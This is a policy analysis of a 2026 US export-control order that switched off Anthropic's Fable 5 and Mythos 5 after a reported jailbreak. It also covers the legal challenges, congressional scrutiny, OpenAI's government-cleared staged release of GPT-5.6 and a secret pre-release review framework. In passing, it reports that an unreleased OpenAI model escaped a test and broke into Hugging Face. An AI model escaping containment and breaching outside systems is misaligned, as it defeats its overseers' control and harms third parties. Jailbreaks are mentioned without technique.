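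Some of the evidence for such a shift is weaker than it looks. The senators say that the share price of a Chinese lab on a US trade blacklist roughly doubled after the order, but they don't name the lab. If they mean Z.ai, the first major Chinese AI developer to go public, it released a strong new model that same week, which might have raised its share price without the order. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. Nearly all of that period came before the order, which may have encouraged a shift that low prices had already started.

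European politicians reacted quickly. Thomas Regnier, a spokesperson for the European Commission, said the case "further underlines Europe's need for technological sovereignty", according to CEPA. Aura Salla, a member of the European Parliament and former Meta executive, said Europe couldn't keep building on access that a foreign government can switch off overnight. She wanted Europe to build its own frontier AI and reserve its market mainly for European technology.

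It's harder to find action that the order caused. The Commission had announced its sovereignty package, with plans for European cloud and AI infrastructure, shortly before 12 June. At about the same time, a group of companies in Britain including BAE Systems and Thales UK announced plans for a "fully sovereign frontier AI model", according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. The order gives these projects a better argument for their budgets. At the G7 summit in France that month, Lutnick offered "trusted partners" privileged access to the latest models. The offer might reassure governments that qualify, but Washington could still withdraw it.

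Anthropic's Indian partner Tata Consultancy Services plans to provide Claude to 50,000 employees in 56 countries. An order worded like June's would cut off nearly all of them if it covered the models they use. RUSI expects restrictions on American models to make countries in Asia, Africa and Latin America more reluctant to rely on them. It counts Sarvam, an Indian developer, among the national and regional model projects already under way in those regions.

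### Encryption in the 1990s

The United States has tried before to keep useful software from foreigners, by classifying strong encryption as a munition. A company that let a foreign national see cryptographic source code could violate export law, and the release of PGP, a free encryption program, in the early 1990s led to a federal investigation. But researchers had published the underlying mathematics, and foreign competitors could write their own programs. According to a sponsored post by the company QA, published by the professional association ISACA, strong encryption had also become too valuable to the economy for the government to keep most of the restrictions past the early 2000s.

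AI models meet two of those conditions, since they are valuable and foreign competitors make them. They meet a third only in part, because a frontier model takes an enormous amount of computing power, so fewer people can rebuild it than PGP, which one programmer could write. Anthropic also withdrew Fable 5 in an evening, whereas nobody could recall PGP once people had copied it. A control on a hosted model can therefore hold better than the encryption controls did, as long as nobody publishes an equivalent. GLM-5.2 is more like PGP, since a letter to Z.ai wouldn't recover the copies people already have.

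## Criteria, appeal and withdrawal

Anthropic could turn Fable 5 back on as quickly as it had turned it off, so the June order was much easier to reverse than the encryption controls had been. But Lutnick had imposed the order "until further notice", and nobody outside the government knew what would persuade him to lift it.

### The kill-switch critique

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, published a fairly mild criticism three days after the order. He thought Commerce had at least a plausible legal basis, unlike the Pentagon in its earlier action against Anthropic. He objected that Lutnick had sent a "standardless export letter" during a factual dispute and a personal quarrel. He wrote that even if Anthropic persuaded Commerce to drop the control, the country would still have no rules on when the government may license a frontier model, and Congress would have to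 write them.

Krikorian listed four things that any such shutdown should have, and thought the June order had none of them.

- **A stated threshold.** The regulation Lutnick used refers to an "unacceptable risk", and Commerce had published nothing about which models or jailbreaks would meet that test.
- **A reason in writing.** Lutnick's letter mentioned military intelligence users but, as Harvard Law Review noted, didn't explain what they could do with these two models.
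- **A way to contest the decision.** Krikorian saw none. The export regulations do contain some procedures, though they would have been of little use in June.
- **An independent check.** The government's AI testing unit, CAISI, belongs to the department that issued the order. Krikorian adds that the administration told CAISI to stop publishing while Anthropic was carrying the order out.

R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, was more worried about the precedent. Now that Commerce has used export controls this way, any later administration can use them against any AI company it finds inconvenient, without showing actual harm. R Street also thought the order would discredit export controls, because companies try to game rules that look arbitrary.

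Rostoum's commentary for CEPA emphasizes that the government's earlier testing did little to protect Anthropic. She writes that the government had "reviewed and cleared" Fable 5 before launch and that the model was gone within 24 hours of a corporate complaint. "Cleared" is too strong, because the review was voluntary and the president's order of 2 June ruled out any preclearance requirement. But she is right that a developer could cooperate with the testers and still have no assurance that its model would be available the following week.

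### Whether the order was wrong and whether anyone could tell

R Street and CEPA mostly argue that the order was a mistake, because other models could do the same thing and the prompt amounted to asking for a repair. Krikorian, by contrast, was inclined to believe the officials who had seen the security briefings, but he complained that Anthropic and Sacks had given incompatible accounts and that "nothing public lets us tell" which was true.

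The complaints are best kept separate because they depend on different evidence. If Commerce now published a test showing that Amazon's rewording had unlocked Mythos-level attacks, R Street would lose its best argument, but Krikorian could still fairly ask why it had taken Commerce six months. The missing paperwork doesn't show that Fable 5 was safe, since officials can follow a bad procedure and still make the right decision.

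The order looks like an overreaction to what Amazon found, because Anthropic's smallest model could write the same exploit. But nobody outside the government can rule out that officials knew of something worse, perhaps from one of the five unnamed companies. The second complaint is therefore stronger. It is also more useful to an official designing the next restriction, who can write down the reasons for it even without being able to guarantee that it is right.

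### Applying for a license

Anthropic had three formal options on the evening of 12 June. One was to apply for a license, and Lutnick's letter explained how. The export regulations normally give the government 90 days from registering an application to decide it or refer it to the president, but some steps, such as checks on the foreign recipient, don't count toward the 90 days. If Anthropic had applied that night, it could still have been waiting in September, more than two months after the models came back.

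It would also have had trouble filling in the form, because exporters normally name the item's recipients, and Fable 5 was on sale to the public.

A license application would also have involved more departments than Commerce's decision to impose the requirement, because the State, Defense and Energy departments review applications. Lutnick could restrict the models without the Pentagon's formal agreement, but the Pentagon would have reviewed Anthropic's request for relief. At the time, the Pentagon was arguing in court that Anthropic was a national security risk.

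### Appealing to the Under Secretary

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 756* allows "any person directly and adversely affected" by one of its administrative actions to appeal to the Under Secretary. The bureau's *§ 756.2 Appeal from an administrative action* excludes some actions, including issuing a regulation and most penalties. A private letter to one company appears to be neither, so Anthropic could probably have appealed. Some of its customers might also have qualified.

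The procedure's one real advantage is that an appeal could have produced the written explanation Krikorian wanted. A 2006 text of the rule, *§ 756.2 Appeal from an administrative action* in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires the Under Secretary to answer in writing and give reasons.

But the Under Secretary is Kessler, who runs BIS and would have been reviewing a letter signed by his boss, Lutnick. Commerce might also have argued that an action by the Secretary wasn't an action by BIS. The same text requires a decision only within "a reasonable time" and makes that decision final. The restriction stays in force during the appeal unless the Under Secretary agrees to suspend it. This process might work for a clerical error, such as a notice that names the wrong product, but it isn't an independent check on a decision the president has approved.

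### Going to court

A company that disagrees with a federal agency usually sues under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which lets a judge set aside a decision that is "arbitrary and capricious", roughly meaning badly reasoned or unsupported by the evidence the agency had. The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) exempts Commerce's actions under it from the APA's rules on public comment and judicial review (50 U.S.C. § 4821). Anthropic therefore couldn't simply have asked a judge whether Amazon's report justified the order.

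It could still have claimed that Commerce had violated the Constitution or exceeded the powers Congress gave the department. The second kind of claim is hard to win. Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, argued that Commerce had violated "clear and mandatory legal limits" by restricting exports to it over human rights. The company lost in 2022 at the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, in an opinion by Judge Gregory Katsas. FedEx lost a similar case that year, in an opinion by Judge Patricia Millett, after objecting that Commerce could punish it for carrying packages without knowing that their contents were restricted.

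Under such a demanding test, Anthropic would have struggled to win on whether answering a prompt is an export, because the question is arguable. Its argument about § 4817, the provision on emerging technology, was stronger. That section requires public notice and comment, and because the requirement is in ECRA, the exemption from the APA doesn't remove it. But Lutnick had also relied on the military-intelligence rule, which has no such requirement, and Anthropic would have had to defeat both grounds.

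A constitutional claim might have gone better. In August a federal judge, Rita Lin, ruled for Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon. She found that the government should have heard the company before penalizing it and hadn't shown any urgency that excused its failure to do so (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Commerce would have had a stronger claim of urgency in June, since it had a recent report of a jailbreak in a model that anyone could use.

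Time was the other obstacle. In the Washington branch of the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic filed an emergency motion on 11 March and the court refused it on 8 April, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. That took 28 days, ten more than the June order lasted. Courts sometimes move faster, but the judges also wrote that the company faced a "relatively contained risk of financial harm", which they weighed against interfering with military procurement during a war. Anthropic negotiated over the June order instead of suing.

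### The Legion lawsuit

A customer sued instead. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company, makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers and depends on Anthropic's models. It filed *Legion LegalTech v. United States* in the federal district court in Washington on 23 June, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion asked the judge to throw out the order and said it would seek an injunction to block it in the meantime. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", arguing that a company that falls behind in AI during a suspension can't catch up afterwards.

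Legion was a well-placed plaintiff because some of its developers were Canadians working in Canada. The order applied only to foreigners, so if most American customers had sued, Commerce could have argued that Anthropic had cut them off. But the order would have kept Legion's Canadian developers off Fable 5 even if Anthropic had been able to check everyone's nationality.

MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under ECRA, the APA and the sanctions statute, IEEPA. ECRA's exemption would have been an obstacle to the APA claim. The IEEPA claim looks odd, because Lutnick hadn't relied on that law, but it allowed Legion to argue that a model and its answers are "informational materials" that the government may not restrict. A similar argument had helped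 TikTok in September 2020, when a judge in the same court blocked part of President Trump's ban on the app, partly because TikTok users exchange such materials.

No judge ruled on any of this. Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, as its own lawyers report in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The TikTok litigation ended similarly. President Biden revoked the orders against TikTok and WeChat in June 2021, and the parties had dismissed the cases as moot by August, according to Thompson Hine's *TikTok and WeChat national security cases are dismissed* (2021). But Trump had announced those bans 45 days before they were due to take effect, so judges had time to examine them first, whereas Lutnick's letter took effect as soon as it arrived.

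Legion might have been able to continue its case. American courts sometimes refuse to treat a dispute as over when the defendant remains free to repeat what it did, and Lutnick had expressly kept that freedom. But a small company that has its software back has little reason to keep paying for a test case.

### Questions from Congress

Two House Democrats, Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu, and two House Republicans, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June. In the letter, published by Liccardo's office, they asked for answers by 26 June and offered to hold a classified session if necessary. No reply from Commerce has become public. In testimony the following month, reported by S&P Global, Kessler partly answered some of the questions.

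| What the members asked | What has become public |
|---|---|
| Did Commerce complete the interagency and public notice process in § 4817? | Kessler said there was no interagency review and none was required |
| What facts support the finding about military intelligence? | Only the general worry in Lutnick's letter |
| Which technical evaluations did Commerce use, and who took part? | Kessler referred to CAISI, without giving details |
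| Do unrestricted models have the same capability, and did Commerce test them all to one standard? | Anthropic's comparison, but none from Commerce |
| Did Commerce first ask Anthropic to pause or fix the model, and when? | Conflicting accounts from officials and Anthropic |
| What would end the requirement, and who decides? | No criteria; Lutnick signed the letters that ended it |
| Will other developers get such letters? | Kessler said companies know that BIS has the tools |

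Kessler appeared before the House Committee on Foreign Affairs to discuss his budget. Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, asked him whether Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House before the letter went out, and he would neither confirm nor deny it. When she pressed him on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he replied that this was the job of CAISI, another part of the department.

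He also called the government's assessments "independent". They may well have been independent of Amazon and Anthropic, which matters because both had a stake. But if an assessment stays inside Commerce, no one else can use it to check the department's decision.

The Treasury, the NSA and the White House were all involved along with Lutnick, even though there was no formal review. But officials who join a phone call, unlike reviewers of a license application, don't have to put a position on record. A recorded objection from the State Department about Canada or Britain might have narrowed the order.

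Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government increasingly makes major policy in private letters to single companies. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement. The committee had some leverage because BIS wanted to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million. Kessler said he expected more rules on releasing frontier models, but didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security".

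### How the order ended

Lutnick lifted the restrictions in two steps. In a letter of 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, he wrote that talks with Anthropic had "yielded significant progress". Commerce had looked at the "diversion risks" and was satisfied with the safeguards. Anthropic could therefore provide Mythos 5 without a license to the organizations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed under the original order. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time".

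Axios couldn't establish how Anthropic had resolved the government's concerns. Commerce also published no criteria for the list, so a hospital left off had no way to know what to change.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) analyzes his letter. The law firm had represented Legion, so it isn't a neutral reader, but it quotes the main terms. Anthropic had made three commitments:

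1. to look for security risks actively and deal with them;
2. to work with the government on protocols and standards for releasing current and future models;
3. to tell the government about malicious activity.

Anthropic gave more detail in its own announcement that day. It promised the government access to frontier models for testing before release, fast sharing of information about jailbreaks, and dedicated computing power for joint research. The announcement also included the new classifier, the only item aimed directly at Amazon's technique. Most of the other items concerned future models, so Commerce got much more than a fix for that technique.

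Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement "should circumstances change" or if Anthropic failed to keep its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. The precise terms of the commitments are also secret, so outsiders couldn't check a claim by Commerce that Anthropic had broken one.

Other developers can't learn much from the settlement either. They don't know whether Lutnick was satisfied by the classifier, by the promises about future models, or by Anthropic's evidence that the jailbreak was minor. A company that receives a similar letter might spend two weeks training a classifier when the government mainly wants early access to its next model.

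Customers had no part in any of this, and Spencer Fane advises them to protect themselves by contract. An 18-day shutdown is too long for the credits that providers usually give for short outages, but may be too short to let a customer cancel. The firm suggests clauses that deal specifically with a shutdown ordered by the government and say who pays for moving to another model. It also suggests requiring the provider to warn customers if the government threatens an order. A warning requirement would hardly have helped on 12 June, because even by the government's account the warnings had begun only that day.

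### Whether the order was political

R Street called Anthropic a "disfavored firm", and CEPA saw a pattern in which the administration increases pressure each time Anthropic declines a request. The best evidence for this comes from the Pentagon dispute, which Judge Lin's ruling describes in detail.

In late 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of its models. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. At a meeting on 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or declare it essential to national security and compel it to supply its models. These threats are hard to reconcile, since a government doesn't normally force a company it considers a security risk to supply its military.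 On 27 February Trump called Anthropic's staff "Leftwing nut jobs" and told every federal agency to stop using its technology.

The government justified its actions in a four-page memorandum, which it wrote only after taking two of the three actions that Anthropic challenged. The memorandum relied heavily on the claim that Anthropic could access its models through a back door after delivering them. In court the government backed away from that claim and conceded that the models were no riskier than any other company's. Its remaining reason was that it didn't trust Anthropic. Lin concluded that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism.

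On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit came to nearly the opposite conclusion about a parallel designation under a different statute. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), two of the three judges found the designation reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation. Katsas, who again wrote the opinion, took seriously Hegseth's worry that an "overly constrained" model might shut down during a military operation. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that in May the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, had told the judges there was a "very real prospect of new red lines" from Anthropic.

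Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the hearing she had called the Pentagon's conduct "spectacular overreach", according to *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’* (Whitford, 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending on 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

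Neither court was considering the June order. A different department issued it, after a report from a company that had invested billions in Anthropic, and Lutnick withdrew it in less than three weeks. Anthropic wasn't the only developer under pressure, since the government also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 that month. Anthropic said Mythos 5 had the strongest cyber capabilities of any model, which is a reasonable basis for starting with Anthropic.

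Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, writing in a post quoted by Rozenshtein that it proved the Pentagon had been right to have "kicked [Anthropic] out of our building". The government reportedly had no plans to place the same restrictions on other models with comparable cyber capabilities. Spencer Fane also notes that Lutnick addressed the withdrawal letter to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, not to Amodei, whom the administration had been attacking. The choice of addressee suggests that personal hostility had affected the dispute, but it is weak evidence about why the government issued the order.

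On this evidence, officials who already distrusted Anthropic seem more likely to have given it less time and less benefit of the doubt than to have invented a danger to punish it. OpenAI agreed to a request, while officials say Anthropic refused one, so either the refusal or officials' hostility could explain why only Anthropic got a letter. The House members pursued this point by asking when Commerce first contacted Anthropic and what the department asked for.

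A published threshold would have helped the government as much as Anthropic. If Commerce could show that Fable 5 failed a test that GPT-5.5 passed, it would have a good answer to the charge of favoritism.

### The government's case for acting this way

The government has a serious reply to these criticisms. When a jailbreak works on a model that is open to the public, anyone who learns the wording can use it within minutes. An agency that published a proposal and took comments before acting would advertise the flaw for weeks. Also, if officials switch off a hosted model without good reason, customers lose it only temporarily, but nobody can undo an attack on a bank or a hospital.

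Some of the evidence may also have been secret. If the NSA knew that a particular foreign service was trying to reach Mythos 5, publishing that fact could have exposed how it knew. A developer could also tune a model to fall just below a precise public threshold. In June, Commerce couldn't easily have published a threshold for jailbreaks, because the industry hadn't yet agreed on how to measure them.

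The government can argue that negotiation worked. Selected organizations regained access to Mythos 5 after two weeks, and Fable 5 returned with a classifier that blocks the reported technique. A license application or a lawsuit would probably have taken longer.

The argument from speed is convincing for the first few days. In an emergency, a federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but must give reasons, and the order normally expires after 14 days unless the judge extends it. Lutnick could have acted just as fast on 12 June and still put an expiry date in the letter and promised to hear Anthropic the following week.

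Secrecy is a fairly weak reason for withholding the evidence. Part 756 already includes procedures for protecting national security information when a court reviews BIS's actions, and the House members had offered to meet in private. According to Lin's ruling, the Pentagon had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months. If Anthropic still had staff with the right clearances in June, officials could have shown them classified evidence. Amazon's report came from a private company, and Anthropic was able to show it to Moussouris, so it didn't need that protection.

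Anthropic's agreement to the quick resolution doesn't show that the order was justified, because the company was negotiating with its two best models switched off. Because the dispute ended quickly, no court made the government produce its evidence. The Pentagon's claim about a back door was discredited only because a judge made officials defend it. Commerce's claims about Fable 5 may be much better founded, and it could have published an unclassified account of them on 30 June, when the emergency was over.

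## Government clearance without a license rule

In the last week of June, while Anthropic was still negotiating, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit a model similar in ability to Fable 5 to a short list of customers, and OpenAI agreed. Commerce never sent OpenAI a letter like the one that stopped Fable 5, and the officials had no license rule to enforce. They had an executive order that President Trump had signed on 2 June, ten days before the shutdown, under which everything a developer does is supposed to be voluntary.

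### The executive order of 2 June

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), applies to "covered frontier models" but leaves officials to determine which models qualify. Trump gave the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to develop a classified set of tests for "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set a threshold. The NSA director then decides which models have crossed it, after consulting the National Cyber Director and others. The threshold concerns only cyber capabilities, so a model that was very good at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking would not be covered.

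CISA may struggle with its share of the work. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, notes that the administration has cut the agency's staff by a third and forced out nearly all of its senior career officials. Commerce has CAISI but is only on the list of departments to consult.

The same agencies had 60 days to design a framework through which a developer could:

1. ask the government whether a model under development counts as covered;
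2. give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners";
3. work with the government to choose those partners, who get early access partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

In the text, the 30 days come before the release to partners, although news reports often describe them as a window before public release. Trump set no limit on how long the partners may have the model to themselves, so a developer that followed every step could wait considerably longer than 30 days to sell its model to the public.

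The length of the window had been contentious. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, Trump was due to sign a draft on 21 May that allowed up to 90 days. He rejected it hours before the signing, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days. BGR's Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the cut to 30 days a minor win for the industry and wrote that companies still feared a voluntary system would later become mandatory.

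Section 3(c) addresses that fear by providing that nothing in the section "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. Officials therefore can't cite the section as authority for a license rule, but the disclaimer doesn't forbid a rule that rests on some other law. Section 5 preserves the departments' existing authority, so Commerce kept its export powers. Section 5 also gives nobody a right to enforce the order, so a developer that officials had pressed into seeking permission couldn't sue to enforce the disclaimer.

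### The staged release of GPT-5.6

According to a source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, OpenAI had been working with officials on the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, since before Anthropic's shutdown. On Wednesday 24 June, its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it. The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) and the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) asked OpenAI to limit the release. Axios called it the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. A source said that GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and that the government now treated models of that caliber this way.

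Altman told his staff the same day, in a Thursday memo quoted by The Information, that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period", and that he hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later. On Friday 26 June, OpenAI released the model's three versions, Sol, Terra and Luna, to about 20 organizations. The government had approved each one, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026). The Stack traces the figure to Bloomberg, which reported that 20 partners had access through Amazon's cloud service, so the full list may have been somewhat longer.

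OpenAI described the arrangement more mildly in public than Altman had. Its announcement mentions trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also said it sent names and the government gave feedback. OpenAI could have sent the names as a courtesy or waited for the government to approve each one, and Altman's memo suggests that it waited.

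OpenAI objected in the same announcement that this kind of process shouldn't become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from businesses, cyber defenders and others who needed them. The company cooperated because it thought this was the strongest path to a broad release within weeks. Its own safety policy apparently didn't require the delay, since Sol had not reached the level the company calls "Cyber Critical". In tests against Firefox and Chrome, Sol had found the beginnings of an exploit but hadn't produced a working one. Officials also looked beyond the scope of Trump's order. Quartz (2026) lists the model's abilities in biology and coding, as well as cybersecurity, among the reasons for federal scrutiny.

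CAISI tested the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for the wider launch. A White House official disputed this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

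The official was right that no law required permission. But the decision doesn't seem to have rested entirely with the company, which had just said it would have preferred to do something else. And if the government grants no permission, a developer has nothing to rely on when officials change their minds, even after weeks of testing. Anthropic had let the government test Fable 5 before launch, but that did not help it on 12 June.

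### The framework finished in August

Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. Three days later, White House staff went over it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some other companies. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that several smaller firms also attended that day's meeting. However, a source quoted in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) said that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework itself.

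The White House doesn't plan to publish its AI framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) points out that this leaves allies uncertain too, because nobody has said whether a foreign government can be a trusted partner.

Even the companies at the meeting may not have a copy of the final text. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September, the White House shared a draft, companies sent back changes, and officials then presented the final version but let nobody scan or photograph it. Industry is essentially working from memory. Most of what the public knows comes from people briefed on the meeting, whose accounts appear in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August:

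- A covered model is a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. Neither phrase has a clear definition.
- The review lasts up to 30 days. Officials from several parts of the administration take part, with no single office in charge.
- During the review the model stays in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it and limits on access by the developer's own employees.
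- Companies should submit a version as close as possible to the one they will release.
- Open models are outside the framework, and nothing in it restricts them once they are out.

The limit on employees is the most surprising of these. Nolan notes that it seems to reach a company's internal use of an unreleased model, which many earlier proposals left out. Internal use matters because one of the OpenAI models that escaped a test in July and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, was unreleased. But a strict limit would hurt a developer whose engineers already work with the new model, and if it applied to the safety team, it could delay the repairs officials wanted. The published accounts don't establish how strict the limit is.

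One source told Axios that the definition amounts to the government telling companies they know when they're making a new frontier model, "you know what I mean". That may well be true for three or four leading labs, but the definition doesn't help a company slightly behind them, which has to guess whether its next model will count.

The framework also has no process for publicly reporting real-world incidents that advanced models cause before release, such as the one at Hugging Face.

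### The suit for the text

On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, asked four agencies for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal records, subject to nine exemptions. It also asked which companies were taking part and what law authorized the arrangement. According to its court brief, *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), only ONCD addressed the substance of the requests that month, saying it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources.

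Protect Democracy sued on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) argues that a "secret de facto regulatory regime" now governs frontier models, and that courts can't review action they can't identify. It also cites an official who acknowledged to Axios in August that the framework was unclassified but didn't see that as a reason to share it with everyone.

The government first responded with 132 pages, almost entirely redacted. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in them except that OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request and reached an agreement with the government. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the administration declined to produce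 the key documents anyway. On 30 October, ONCD wrote on behalf of all four agencies that it had found 30 records totaling 60 pages and would release none.

The government did have to list what it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the list:

| Record | Pages | Date |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July |
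| Draft executive order on AI security, with discussion of legal authorities | 7 | 24 May |
| 28 messages to AI labs identifying trusted partners cleared for early access | 46 | 25 June to 17 September |

The list reveals more than the 132 pages did. The government withheld the framework partly under the FOIA exemption for national security, which covers only properly classified information. That doesn't fit well with the official's remark in August. Someone may have classified the document since then, or it may contain classified passages, but ONCD maintained that it couldn't release any part of the seven pages.

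The government pointed to a draft executive order as the record of the framework's legal authority. A president can direct agencies by executive order, but needs authority from a statute or the Constitution to bind a private company. A draft order is therefore enough for a truly voluntary framework, but it would be very weak support for one in which officials decide who may buy a product.

The 28 messages begin the day before OpenAI's preview and continue for ten weeks after GPT-5.6 went on general sale. Officials withheld them, saying that the partner lists derive from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted to ONCD. This supports Altman's account of events in June, though the White House could still reply that clearing a customer for a preview is different from permitting a release. The later messages probably concern later models. One candidate is Astra, which OpenAI had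 released by 9 September and which was the first to reach the company's highest level of cyber risk. But the list of messages doesn't identify any models, and it may end at 17 September only because the agencies stopped searching then. Google said on 21 July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, but that was before the framework existed.

Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions by 6 November.

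### Whether a developer can refuse

If OpenAI had turned down the request on 25 June and sold GPT-5.6 to everyone the next day, it would have broken no rule in the executive order. But Commerce could have sent it an "is informed" letter by that evening, and Fable 5 had by then been off for 13 days with no end in sight. OpenAI could have argued, with good reason, that answering a prompt isn't an export, but its best model would probably have been switched off while it did so.

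In October a senior official confirmed that companies should think this way. Emil Michael is the Pentagon's chief technology officer and a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force on AI, where he handles relations with the labs. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reports that The Information asked him whether export controls were an appropriate way to keep the labs in line, after another official had named them as one possible means of pressure. He said they were. He gave the example of Anthropic, which he said refused to pull back a jailbroken model and was under export controls within two hours.

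Kessler had told Congress in July that the order was based on an evaluation of the model's risks. Michael presented it as the result of a refusal. Both descriptions may be accurate, but other developers will remember Michael's when the White House contacts them.

The threat of a shutdown can work even if a shutdown is unlikely. Anthropic's Fable 5 was off for 18 days, and GPT-5.6 spent 13 days in preview. If a day of shutdown did a company the same harm as a day of delay, agreeing to the delay would be the better choice only if the chance of a shutdown was above 72%. But a shutdown after launch also breaks products that customers have built and frightens other customers. If each day of shutdown does three times as much harm as a day of delay, the threshold falls to 24%. OpenAI also couldn't know in June that Anthropic's shutdown would end after 18 days.

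Anthropic has even less freedom to refuse, because Lutnick can restore the controls if the company breaks the commitments that ended the June order. Those commitments cover future models, but it's unclear whether skipping one pre-release review would count as a breach. No other developer is known to have accepted this risk in writing.

The official description of the process as voluntary has some support, though. OpenAI called its own participation voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's position. Developers also have reasons to cooperate, since government testers may find flaws that the company missed. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) cites a source who said the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", which is a weaker motive than fear of an order. Michael promised urgency if there were ever "a real issue", so he may not have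 meant a company that merely declines a routine test.

Handing over a model for testing is therefore probably voluntary for most developers most of the time. This changes once officials have asked a company to hold back a particular model. If a developer had openly refused such a request and faced no consequences, that would be good evidence that companies can say no, but no such case is known. The only known refusal, if it was one, was Anthropic's.

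### Speed, flexibility and secret tests

Officials who want two weeks to test a model can't wait for Congress to pass a law. Trump's order led to a finished framework in 60 days, and GPT-5.6 went from request to public release in about 15 days. The request also did less damage than the June order, because no customer lost a model it was already using and OpenAI had to check a list of organizations instead of the nationality of millions of people.

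A framework that officials can rewrite in a week suits a technology that changes every few months. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP*, for the Daily Signal, that defenders of keeping the framework secret cited national security and the fact that the document was still changing. Officials had already told companies that they might extend the framework to open-weight models.

The case for secrecy is strongest for the tests. If the NSA published its exact benchmark, developers could tune their models to it, and foreign intelligence services would learn which attacks worry the agency most. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told Mitchell that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works".

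That seems right. Publishing the seven pages would not expose the threshold, which belongs to the separate classified process, just as a driving examiner can publish the rules of the road without revealing the test route. Speed and flexibility don't require secrecy either, because an agency can post seven pages on its website in an afternoon and replace them when they change.

### Companies outside the room

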